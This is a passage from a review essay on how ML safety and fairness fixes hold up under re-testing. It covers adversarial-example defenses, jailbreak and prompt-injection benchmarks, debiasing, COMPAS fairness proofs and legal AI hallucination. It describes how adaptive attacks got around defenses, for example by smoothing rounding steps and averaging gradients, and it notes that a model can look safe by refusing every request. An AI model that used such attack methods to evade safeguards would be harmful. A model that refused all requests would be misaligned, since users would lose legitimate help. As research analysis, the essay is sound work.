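The second entry shows how a fix can raise a test score without making a model more robust. It adds a component called MeanSparse to the leading model, raising the AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%. Under attacks designed to account for MeanSparse, the score was 73.10%, slightly lower than without it. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest figure anyone has found, so MeanSparse is second. Bunzel, who uses only AutoAttack scores, calls it the most robust model on the track.

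### Which language model benchmarks catch on

Researchers built many benchmarks for language model failures soon after ChatGPT's release. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) searched for every benchmark published by November 1, 2024 on jailbreaks, hallucination or prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model will read). They found 31 and compared them with 382 other papers on the same topics.

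Two of the researchers tried to run each benchmark's code, allowing four hours for setup and repairs. The reported percentages imply that 12 benchmarks ran as supplied, 9 ran after repairs and 3 didn't run. The other 7 had no public code. Chu and colleagues describe 61% of the benchmarks as needing modification, but that figure includes those 7.

Chu and colleagues measured adoption by counting citations per day. A benchmark's citations rose with the h-index of its most prominent author (a correlation of 0.71). An author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. Benchmarks with working code also got more citations than those without accessible code. The researchers found no significant link between citations and coding standards, such as how easy the code is to maintain.

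Chu and colleagues claim only a correlation, and their results don't establish that researchers choose benchmarks by reputation instead of quality. Prominent authors may write better questions, which a program that checks code style can't detect. Citations also don't show who used a benchmark, since many papers cite one only as background. Only 24 benchmarks had public code to run, so the study could easily have missed a modest preference for well-written code.

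The code for only 5 of the 13 hallucination benchmarks ran without changes. If two teams repair the same benchmark differently and then publish different hallucination rates, readers can't tell whether the difference comes from the models or the repairs. The scoring can also mislead, because common scoring rules provably reward a model for guessing when it doesn't know the answer.

### How much of the problem the benchmarks cover

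*Talk is (Not) Cheap* uses its collection of 932 papers to check whether benchmarks cover the jailbreaks and related attacks that researchers have described. It divides attacks into 24 categories, based on four attacker aims and six kinds of protection that an attacker might get around. The three main benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, cover at most 6 of the 24 categories, and three other well-known benchmarks add none.

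The figure depends on whether one counts categories or attack types. The categories vary greatly in size, and the covered ones contain about 80% of the 507 attack types in the audit's catalog. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* prefers the lower figure, based on categories, because the number of known types in a category partly reflects how much attention researchers have given it. That is a fair point, but listing a category separately doesn't necessarily make it important. For someone choosing a defense, the useful figure would be the share of real attacks that the benchmarks represent, which neither percentage measures.

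Benchmarks probably didn't create this concentration. Attacks on safety training already made up 92% of the distinct attacks from the second half of 2023, before the three main benchmarks came out in 2024. The benchmarks seem to reflect interests researchers already had.

By the first half of 2026, the share had fallen to 74%, while attacks that aim to take over a model's tools had grown from 5% to 16%. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test for tool takeover, so they may have encouraged this research. But companies were also giving models more tools in those years, which would have drawn researchers to the subject anyway.

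### Safety scores that rise with capability

A safety score can improve even if nobody has worked on safety. Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how far safety benchmarks measure anything other than a model's general ability. They took the results of dozens of language models on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined them into one capability score for each model *m*:

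*c*ₘ = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *z*ₘⱼ

Here *z*ₘⱼ is the model's result on test *j*, adjusted so that all tests use the same scale. The weights *w*ⱼ make the combined score *c*ₘ vary as much as possible between models. Ren and colleagues then calculated how closely scores on each safety benchmark followed *c*ₘ. Many followed it closely and also rose with the amount of computing used to train the model. A company could therefore train a larger model, score higher on such a benchmark and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

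An improvement on a benchmark can be real even when scores correlate highly with capability. A model that knows more may invent fewer court cases, which helps a lawyer who relies on it, whatever the reason. Missing knowledge is also a plausible root cause of some hallucinations, so a more knowledgeable model may remove part of the cause. But crediting the improvement to a particular fix would require comparing models of equal capability with and without it.

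The same calculation can help researchers decide what to study. A failure that becomes rarer as models improve may largely disappear without a special fix, but one that persists or gets worse needs its own explanation.

### The case for benchmarks

Without a shared test, the people who build a defense usually choose the attack they test it against, and they have little reason to choose a strong one. *RobustBench* reports that in a large study, AutoAttack almost always produced lower robustness figures than the original publications. It also invites outsiders to submit adaptive evaluations, so designers can't succeed just by preparing for AutoAttack. MeanSparse lost its apparent lead because RobustBench counts these results.

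Shared results also let outsiders notice drawbacks that individual papers leave out. Bunzel compared RobustBench's models with ordinary classifiers on unaltered images. The 98 models on the main CIFAR-10 track averaged 87.49% accuracy, about 12 points below the best ordinary classifier. The average gap was 7.6 points against ordinary models of the same design, though Bunzel often had to substitute a similar one.

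Competition for robust accuracy does not seem to have further reduced accuracy on unaltered images. The ten most robust models averaged 93.65% on those images, well above the average for the track. Larger networks and additional training data may have raised both scores.

Fairness benchmarks have the advantage of being public and familiar. Fabris and colleagues note that using a well-known dataset suggests researchers didn't make up data to suit their method. Barenstein could find ProPublica's error only because ProPublica had released its files. A similar mistake in a company's private test could go unnoticed for years.

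Benchmarks can also give researchers leads on causes. Simson and colleagues trained simple models to predict, from a dataset's properties, how well each bias mitigation method would work on it. One property, how accurately one can guess a sensitive trait such as race from the other columns, mattered for every method. For some methods, differences in base rates between groups also mattered a lot. These are correlations, but they are specific enough that researchers could test them by changing one property of a dataset, keeping the rest fixed, and checking whether the method stops working.

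Researchers could also design a benchmark to help distinguish a fix for a root cause from a patch. They would first have to agree on which failures belong to a class, then develop a fix on some of them and test it on others that they had kept hidden. A patch fitted to the familiar cases should do much worse on the hidden ones.

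## What happened when fixes were tested again

Re-testing a published fix gives the most direct evidence of whether it was a patch. Researchers measure the same failure in a way the fix's designers did not plan for, and if the fix was a patch, the failure should return. In these tests, most defenses against adversarial examples failed. Two corrections for gender bias had left most of the bias in place, and newer fairness methods did no better than a simple one from 2016. Legal research tools that look up documents still hallucinated, though less often than a general chatbot.

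### What an adaptive evaluation does

The usual attack on an image classifier is a search. It starts from an ordinary image *x*₀ and repeats one step many times:

*x*ᵢ₊₁ = Proj(*x*ᵢ + α · normalize(∇*L*(*x*ᵢ, *y*)))

Here *L* is the classifier's error on the correct label *y*. Its gradient ∇*L* gives the direction of the step, while "normalize" and α set its size. Proj moves the image back within the allowed distance from the original.

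A defense can defeat this search by removing the misclassified images near the original, which is the aim, or by spoiling the gradient so that the search no longer finds them. Both give the same high score. To tell them apart, a tester has to work out why the search fails and build one that works.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call testing with attacks designed for the specific defense the most important part of any paper on a defense. Running the standard attacks proves little, because researchers developed them against earlier defenses. The tester should also keep to the limits in the designers' claim, since an attack that makes large changes to an input doesn't refute a claim of protection against tiny ones.

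### Seven of nine defenses hid the problem

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested nine defenses from papers accepted at ICLR 2018. The defenses' developers had claimed that all nine could withstand an attacker with full access to the model. The team left out two defenses that came with mathematical proofs and one whose developers claimed it was secure only against attackers without such access.

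Seven of the nine defenses made the gradient hard for an attacker to use. Some used steps like rounding, which have no useful gradient, and some made random changes to the image or the network. Others put each image through such a long computation that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became enormous. Athalye and colleagues got around rounding by treating it as a smooth step when they calculated the gradient, and got around randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Accuracy on altered images fell to 9% or less for six of the seven defenses and to 55% for the other.

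One team had tested its defense against a small, fixed set of random resizings and ruled out testing more of them as "computationally impossible". A later attack on the average over all the resizings reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Like most of the other defenses, this one had passed its designers' tests without fixing the weakness.

Nine papers from one conference are a small sample, and one of the six defenses that failed completely was a detection method that its designers said they had not meant as a defense. But all nine had passed the conference's selective peer review, so they were probably better than the average defense of the time.

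### Why adversarial training held up better

The two defenses that Athalye and colleagues could not break both used adversarial training. Madry and colleagues trained their network on altered images found with the search described above, and they repeated the search as the network changed. This training moves the boundaries between the network's categories, at least near the training images. It does not interfere with the gradient, so an attacker can still run the same search, but the network has already been trained on such attacks.

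The designers had also checked for spoiled gradients. One such check is to let the attacker change each image without limit. Any classifier should then fail on every image, so if it still classifies some images correctly, something is wrong with the attack.

"Held up" only means that the re-test did not push accuracy below what the designers had claimed. Madry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy. The other, a faster variant, kept 15% against changes half as large. Madry and colleagues' version scores over 70% against changes of that size. Even so, the method is still in use, including in the leading entry on RobustBench.

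Adding a second defense sometimes made adversarial training worse. *Thermometer encoding* replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers reported 80% accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone. The designers had used a weak attack to produce the training examples, so the network had learned to resist only weak attacks.

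### Two years later, thirteen out of thirteen

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defense papers with an adaptive evaluation rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by early 2020. To see whether better testing had led to better defenses, they attacked thirteen recent defenses from three leading conferences and broke all of them. Most of the defenses added no robustness. The designers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth team did not reply.

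*Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) reports that ten of the thirteen papers had included an adaptive evaluation. The designers' tests were often too weak because they reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried.

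One of the thirteen, called k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the *k* largest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which signals those are, so the network's output changes abruptly and the gradient becomes useless to an attacker, as the designers intended. This is a patch almost by definition, since it blocks the attacker's search for images that fool the network without removing those images.

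All thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues tested failed, but this is not a failure rate for the whole field, because they chose defenses that illustrated different ideas and skipped any they expected to fail in the same way as one already chosen. They reported every defense they chose and released their code so that others could check the attacks. They caution that some of the techniques might still improve robustness in another form.

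A small group of researchers produced this evidence. Carlini worked on both re-tests, and Aleksander Mądry, who helped develop the adversarial training method that held up in 2018, worked on the second. I doubt this matters much, because one working attack refutes a claim of robustness, whoever finds it.

### Gender bias after two corrections

Language software often represents each word as a list of numbers, called a *word embedding*, in which words with similar uses get similar lists. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that a set of embeddings built from Google News completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They measured the gender bias of a word **w** as

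**w** · (**he** − **she**)

This product is positive if the word is closer to "he" than to "she" and negative if it is closer to "she". Their correction changed the lists for words with no inherent gender, such as "nurse", so that the product became zero. In 2018, Zhao and colleagues tried to prevent the bias during training by pushing the information about gender into one number in each list, so that users could leave that number out.

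Both methods greatly reduced the measured bias. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested them in other ways. In one test, a program sorted the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, as measured before the fix, into two groups by similarity. In another, a classifier trained on 1,000 strongly biased words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others. Guessing would be right about half the time.

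| Test | 2016 method: before | 2016 method: after | 2018 method: ordinary embeddings | 2018 method: corrected embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words into two groups | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Predicting the bias of other words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

The corrections changed how close each word was to "he" and "she" but left most other similarities between words unchanged. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A résumé-screening program could still learn to favor words typical of men. Gonen and Goldberg did not test such a program, so their results show that information about gender remained but don't measure how much harm it could do.

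Gonen and Goldberg think removing bias during training is the right approach, but Zhao and colleagues' version of it was also a patch because it relied on the same narrow measure of bias as the 2016 method.

### Newer fairness methods against a simple one

Also in 2016, Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed the standard method of setting a separate cutoff for each group. Hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on it. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) found two mistakes in how researchers had made the comparison.

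Researchers usually set the cutoffs to make error rates exactly equal across groups, while the newer methods left a gap. Closing the last part of that gap can reduce accuracy a lot, so the newer methods looked better. A fair comparison allows every method the same gap, measured as the equalized odds difference, and Cruz and Hardt showed how to choose the most accurate cutoffs for any gap allowed.

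The second mistake was comparing methods that started from different models. If a new method uses a better predictor, it can outperform others for reasons unrelated to fairness. Cruz and Hardt's remedy, *unprocessing*, takes a corrected model and resets its cutoffs to maximize accuracy, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the underlying predictions are.

Researchers trained 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from the US census, using four standard types of model and five newer fairness methods. In each setting, they picked the model with the best underlying predictions and adjusted only its cutoffs. For every allowed gap between groups, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error.

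On three of the five census tasks, the model with the best underlying predictions used one of the newer methods. The advantage may have come from extra computation, since one of these methods took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

Hardt helped invent the winning method, which is a reason for some caution, but he and Cruz searched extensively for the best settings for the competing methods and released their own code. A more serious limitation is that they tested only five of the hundreds of methods that researchers have proposed. They could only test methods with usable code, and they did not test any on images or text.

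Some of the newer fairness methods worked, unlike the broken defenses against adversarial examples, but they didn't work better than separate cutoffs. The comparison used only accuracy and equal error rates, so it didn't account for whether a method corrected a fault in the data, such as biased records of past decisions.

### Legal research tools that look up documents

After invented citations appeared in Mata's lawsuit, companies sold lawyers research tools that retrieve documents before answering. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three such tools, and GPT-4 without retrieval, on 202 legal questions between March and May 2024. They registered the questions in advance, so they could not pick the ones that made the tools look bad. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained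 a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI all hallucinated less than GPT-4, so retrieval helped. But a tool can also lower its hallucination rate by failing to answer. Excluding incomplete answers, the rate is about 20% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw's tool and nearly 50% for Ask Practical Law AI.

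The hallucinations that Magesh and colleagues describe are mostly misreadings of real law, unlike the wholly invented "Varghese" decision in Mata's case. One answer from Westlaw's tool had the Nebraska Supreme Court reversing a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which a state court cannot do. Lexis+ AI presented a rule as valid and cited the case that had overruled it. A lawyer could easily miss such errors because the link works and the case exists.

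Retrieval therefore works fairly well against citations to nonexistent cases, although Westlaw's tool did generate a nonexistent passage of the federal bankruptcy rules. Retrieval only partly prevents legal claims that the cited source doesn't support. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that such claims should count as hallucinations too, since a lawyer needs an authority that supports the claim in the right court and at the right date.

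Some of the remaining errors come from the search. Retrieval programs usually look for similar wording, but a similarly worded case may come from the wrong state or be out of date. Other errors happen when the model reads the right document but confuses a party's argument with the court's decision.

One safeguard may have made errors harder to find. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated law from overruled cases without citing them. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out cases marked as overruled. If so, lawyers didn't see the citation that would have led them to the mistake.

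Re-tests of commercial tools also depend on the companies' cooperation. Thomson Reuters turned down three requests to use its Westlaw tool and granted access only after Magesh and colleagues released their first results.

### Newer tests of legal tools

These figures are old for AI products. The study does not cover LexisNexis's Protégé or Westlaw's CoCounsel, both released in 2025, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). Newer tests use different questions and different definitions of an error, so they can't show how fast the tools are improving.

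The most favorable results come from Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), which tested ChatGPT and legal tools from three smaller companies on 200 research questions. All four gave accurate answers 78–81% of the time, and all scored higher overall than lawyers working without generative AI. ChatGPT, which can search the web, was as accurate as the specialized tools. However, companies could withdraw before publication, and at least one participant is a Vals AI customer. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were all missing.

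The LexisNexis and Westlaw tools did much worse in a narrower test reported in *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026). On 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law, Lexis+ AI was right 64% of the time and Westlaw AI 58%. Answering yes to every question would have been right half the time. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws it should have found. Westlaw AI found 91% but also reported many that did not exist.

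Afane and colleagues included their own tool in the comparison, and it scored 83%. When they checked its apparent errors, many turned out to be omissions in the official answer key, and correcting for these raised its score to 92%. They did not make the same corrections for the commercial tools, whose scores may therefore be somewhat too low. Westlaw AI also accepted only 300 characters of input, so they shortened the background to each question.

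*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), the most recent test, covers eight systems that combine two search methods with four language models. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim, depending on the system and the body of law. Using a newer model did not solve the problem on its own. With GPT-5, the newest model tested, the rate on European data protection law was 20% with one search method and 36% with the other.

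The exact rates warrant some caution. Das and colleagues also report a stricter measure that counts only claims the evidence contradicts. This measure should never be higher than the broader one, but it is in five of the 16 results. Newer models have also since overtaken the ones they used.

*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports similar trouble with NotebookLM, a retrieval tool with access to a small set of relevant briefs. Experienced public defenders asked it 100 questions and found problems in 66% of the answers, including missed legal nuances as well as hallucinations.

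### Are jailbreak defenses harder to test?

Jailbreak defenses have also done badly. When researchers re-tested a dozen published defenses in 2025, most failed against adaptive attacks. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that such failures are unsurprising, because the problem is harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than it was for image classifiers.

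Researchers can precisely define a successful attack on an image classifier as a change to the image that stays within a fixed limit and causes the classifier to give the wrong label. For language models, there is no comparable definition of a "harmful" answer and no natural limit on what a user may type. Some harmful outputs don't count as a new weakness. For example, if a user supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the user gains nothing they didn't already have.

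The problem is harder to solve without a clear definition. Adversarial training works on images because a program can follow the gradient to find a nearly worst-case input, and the model can then be trained on it. Text consists of separate words that a program can't adjust by tiny amounts, and harmfulness is not a quantity with a gradient. People still find stronger attacks on language models than programs do. Designers therefore train models on known attacks or add filters and other protections, but none of these methods lets them state precisely how secure the model is.

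Evaluation is also harder. Researchers often have a second language model judge whether an answer is harmful. A defense that uses a filter similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score and still miss everything the judge misses. A model can also look safe by refusing every request, so testers have to measure its usefulness, which no single test does for a general-purpose model. Companies also change their models without notice, so a re-test may examine a different system from the one originally tested.

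One of the four objections Rando and colleagues discuss is that researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real ones, which are bound to be messier. They accept that attacks on vaguely defined problems are worth publishing when the harm is clear and immediate, but for scientific understanding they prefer narrow, formal problems on which researchers can measure progress. They acknowledge that one such problem, robustness to small image changes, is still largely unsolved after a decade. They reply that researchers who can't solve the narrow problem have little hope of solving the broad one.

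Other researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples. They reason that an image classifier must apply the label "guacamole" to pictures of guacamole but not to pictures of cats, while a language model must never explain how to build explosives. Rando and colleagues answer that a model can express the same knowledge in many ways, which makes "never" hard to define and check. Some defenses monitor a model's internal signals for warning signs, but similar detectors for altered images later failed.

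A third view is that several imperfect protections together may make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that this approach has protected users, but they worry that outsiders can't properly test complicated and secret systems, a problem that has led to serious security failures in other fields.

Newer models seem harder to jailbreak than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of the average attack, but they say that the worst case has barely improved and that rare successes become more dangerous as models become more capable.

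That concession is hard to reconcile with the paper's title. If most people who try a jailbreak now fail, users are safer, even if the fixes are patches. The worst case matters more for the most dangerous requests, where one successful jailbreak could be enough to cause serious harm. For embarrassing or mildly harmful answers, I would give more weight to the average case.

### Weak fixes can start from an explanation

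A fix that fails a re-test is weak, but its designers may still have tried to address the root cause. Thermometer encoding, for example, was based directly on the theory that adversarial examples exist because neural networks behave in a largely linear way. Its designers tried to break that linearity, but the fix still failed. They may have identified the wrong cause, or identified the right one and chosen a poor remedy.

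PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, two other defenses from 2018, were based on the idea that altered images are unlike the images a network normally sees. They tried to move an altered image back among the normal ones before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images that Defense-GAN's image generator could produce, so even a perfect version of that step would have left them unchanged. The re-test therefore gave evidence about the idea behind Defense-GAN as well as about the defense itself.

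Designers sometimes know that their fix is incomplete. In a longer version of their 2016 paper, Bolukbasi and colleagues described the bias that remains in the similarities between words, which they called "indirect bias". Gonen and Goldberg criticized them for not measuring how much of it survived the correction and not offering a way to remove it.

Carlini has a more ordinary explanation for the defenses that failed in 2020. Good adaptive evaluations are difficult, and each of the main conferences received 50 to 100 papers on defenses, more than the available experts could review. Designers who spend six months building a defense and then break it also have nothing to publish. Carlini doesn't think anyone sets out to do a bad evaluation.

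More troubling, the same mistake continued after researchers had explained it. By 2020, designers knew about spoiled gradients, and some argued at length that their defenses did not depend on them. According to Carlini, they were wrong every time. They had read and cited the explanation but still built defenses with the same problem.

A successful re-test is also weak evidence about causes, because separate cutoffs are a patch and did as well as anything Cruz and Hardt tried.

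## Mathematical explanations and the limits they prove

A proof can show that every fix of a certain kind must fail, whereas re-testing can show only that a particular fix failed. Researchers have published such proofs about risk scores, adversarial examples and hallucination. The result on risk scores is simple arithmetic, and it settled much of the technical dispute over COMPAS. The result on adversarial examples concerns an artificial dataset, and critics doubt that real images resemble it. According to the work on hallucination, part of the problem comes from how researchers score language models, which they could change with fairly little effort.

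### What ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about

ProPublica called COMPAS biased because the score made different kinds of errors about Black and white defendants. Northpointe reanalyzed the data and "unequivocally" rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. Both sides could point to the same counts, which appear in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*:

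| Label and outcome within two years | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica compared false positive rates and found that COMPAS had labeled as higher risk 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 23% of the white defendants who did not. Northpointe looked at the defendants labeled higher risk, and found that 63% of the Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% of the white defendants (505 of 854) reoffended. A higher-risk label therefore indicated about the same chance of reoffending for both groups, which Northpointe considered the right test of fairness.

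The difference in errors matters if judges act on the label. If everyone labeled higher risk spent an extra year in custody, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would spend about two and a half months longer in custody, on average, than white defendants.

### Why equal predictive value produces unequal errors

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that an imperfect score can't satisfy both sides when the groups reoffend at different rates. For any group and any cutoff,

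FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the group's base rate (the share who reoffend) and FPR is its false positive rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labeled higher risk who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders labeled low risk.

The equation can be derived by counting people. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the score correctly labels *pN*(1 − FNR) of them higher risk. For each correct label, it wrongly labels (1 − PPV)/PPV other people higher risk. Multiplying the number of correct labels by this ratio gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate.

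Consider two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in both:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders labeled higher risk | 325 | 260 |
| Others labeled higher risk | 217 | 173 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 0.43 | 0.29 |

The group with the higher base rate has more false positives and fewer people who don't reoffend, and both raise its false positive rate. The calculation doesn't depend on race or on how the score works, so rewriting the questionnaire can't remove the conflict unless it makes the predictions perfect.

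Chouldechova found base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in ProPublica's data. The processing error that Barenstein found makes both figures too high, but the argument requires only that they differ. COMPAS had roughly equal predictive value for both groups at every cutoff from 4 up, so moving the cutoff within that range could not have equalized both kinds of error.

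But the equation accounts for only part of the gap that ProPublica reported. COMPAS missed 48% of white reoffenders and 28% of Black reoffenders. If it had missed 28% in both groups, with the same predictive values, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 32%, and the gap in false positive rates would have been 12.5 points instead of 21.4. That would have required a better predictor for white defendants, which the equation doesn't rule out.

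The equation also doesn't explain why the base rates differ. Part of the difference may come from policing, since the data record arrests and, as Chouldechova points out, police solve only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. The 2017 review *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* warns that the criminal records used for prediction can also carry forward earlier unjust treatment. Chouldechova explained why the two definitions of fairness conflict, but finding the root cause of the disparity would still require studying the police, the courts and people's living conditions.

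### A similar proof for probabilities

Many scores estimate a probability instead of sorting people into two categories. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions for such scores:

- In each group, a fraction *v* of the people with score *v* reoffend. This is called calibration.
- People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
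- People who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The reason is that calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate *p*. If *a* is the average score of people who reoffend and *b* the average score of everyone else, then *p* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, which rearranges to

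*b* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*)

If *a* and *b* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the equation can hold for both only when *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which means prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the base rates are almost equal. The result applies to judges' own risk estimates as well as to software.

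This research is unusually clear evidence that a publicized failure led researchers to look for an explanation. According to ProPublica's *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say*, Kleinberg heard about the COMPAS debate and at first hoped to reduce the false positives without lowering the predictive value. "We thought, can we fix it?" he said. His team downloaded ProPublica's data, realized that the conflict was unavoidable, and then proved it. Four groups independently reached the same conclusion within months of the story. ProPublica has an interest in showing that its reporting had influence, but Kleinberg's account is specific, and the papers analyze or discuss the COMPAS case.

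### What researchers did with the fairness proofs

The proofs mean that designers must choose which kind of equality to give up. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS kept predictive value equal and also lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to that for white defendants, it would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders. She suggested that it may be better, at least in some cases, to let predictive value differ and equalize both error rates with separate cutoffs for each group.

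ProPublica reported that when Chouldechova adjusted COMPAS to be wrong equally often about Black and white defendants, its predictive value rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants and stayed at 59% for white defendants. By her own equation, however, if the false positive rate for Black defendants fell to 23.5%, the share of Black reoffenders whom the score missed would rise from 28% to about 51%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how one compares the harm of wrongly detaining someone with the harm of a crime that detention would have prevented.

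Later researchers used these results. *Beyond Incompatibility*, which tested its method on the COMPAS data, offers a way to choose a compromise among the three conditions that Kleinberg and colleagues proved incompatible. The first call for proposals from the NSF and Amazon also welcomed proofs that fairness criteria conflict. Separate cutoffs are weaker evidence of the proofs' influence, because Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed them at about the same time. Courts were slower to respond, and officials in Broward County told ProPublica in 2016 that they had not changed how they used the scores in response to its story or the papers that followed.

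Some critics think the choice between definitions of fairness distracts from whether courts should predict reoffending at all. *Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2018) argues that both sides of the debate accept that risk assessment is for prediction, and that the same data could help courts find out what would lower a defendant's risk. *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (Green, 2020) interprets the proofs as evidence of a deeper conflict between ideas of equality, and argues that fairness measures narrow what people consider when they judge whether a system is just. Green (2021) describes an "escape" from the impossibility, which is to evaluate whether an algorithm reduces injustice instead of whether its predictions satisfy a formula.

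These objections don't challenge the mathematics. They are most convincing where a court can offer help, such as reminders for people likely to miss a hearing. A judge deciding whether to release someone accused of a violent crime will probably make a prediction with or without software, and the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues identified will remain.

### An accurate classifier that is easy to fool

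*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) showed that adversarial training made a network better at classifying ordinary images of handwritten digits when it had few training images, as one might expect if the training teaches the network to ignore irrelevant details. With more training images, the benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training made the network less accurate on ordinary images than standard training did.

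To explain this, they invented a simple classification problem. Each example has a label *y*, which is either +1 or −1, and two kinds of features:

- One strong feature, which equals *y* with probability *p* and −*y* otherwise. In their main example, *p* is 0.95.
- A large number *d* of weak features. Each is a random number from a normal distribution with mean *ηy* and standard deviation 1, where *η* is small.

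With 10,000 weak features, for instance, *η* can be as small as 0.03. The sign of one weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will rely on that average, since the strong feature alone matches the label only 95% of the time.

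Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2*η*, which is 0.06 here. Subtracting 0.06*y* from each weak feature moves its mean from 0.03*y* to −0.03*y*, so the average gives the wrong answer more than 99% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, and a change of 0.06 hardly affects it.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that this problem affects every classifier, however it is trained. If its accuracy on ordinary examples is at least 1 − *δ*, its accuracy under attack is at most

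*δp*/(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.95 and *δ* = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.19, or 19%.

In ordinary data, the strong feature disagrees with the weak ones about 5% of the time, and in those cases the strong feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% accuracy can make mistakes on only 1% of all examples, so it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these disagreements. After the attack, the features disagree about 95% of the time, and the strong feature is right. The classifier cannot distinguish these disagreements from the ordinary ones, so it still follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of them, which limits its accuracy under attack to about 19%.

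In this model, giving up a little ordinary accuracy allows much higher accuracy under attack. At 96% ordinary accuracy, the limit under attack rises to 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

### Do real images have this trade-off?

The proof requires the strong feature to be imperfect, the weak features to supply information it lacks, and the attacker to be able to reverse all the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that their setup implicitly rules out a classifier that is both robust and very accurate. More training data can't remove the conflict between robustness and accuracy, because it is part of the problem they invented. If the strong feature were always right, the conflict would disappear. The theorem shows that a trade-off can exist, but there might not be one for photographs.

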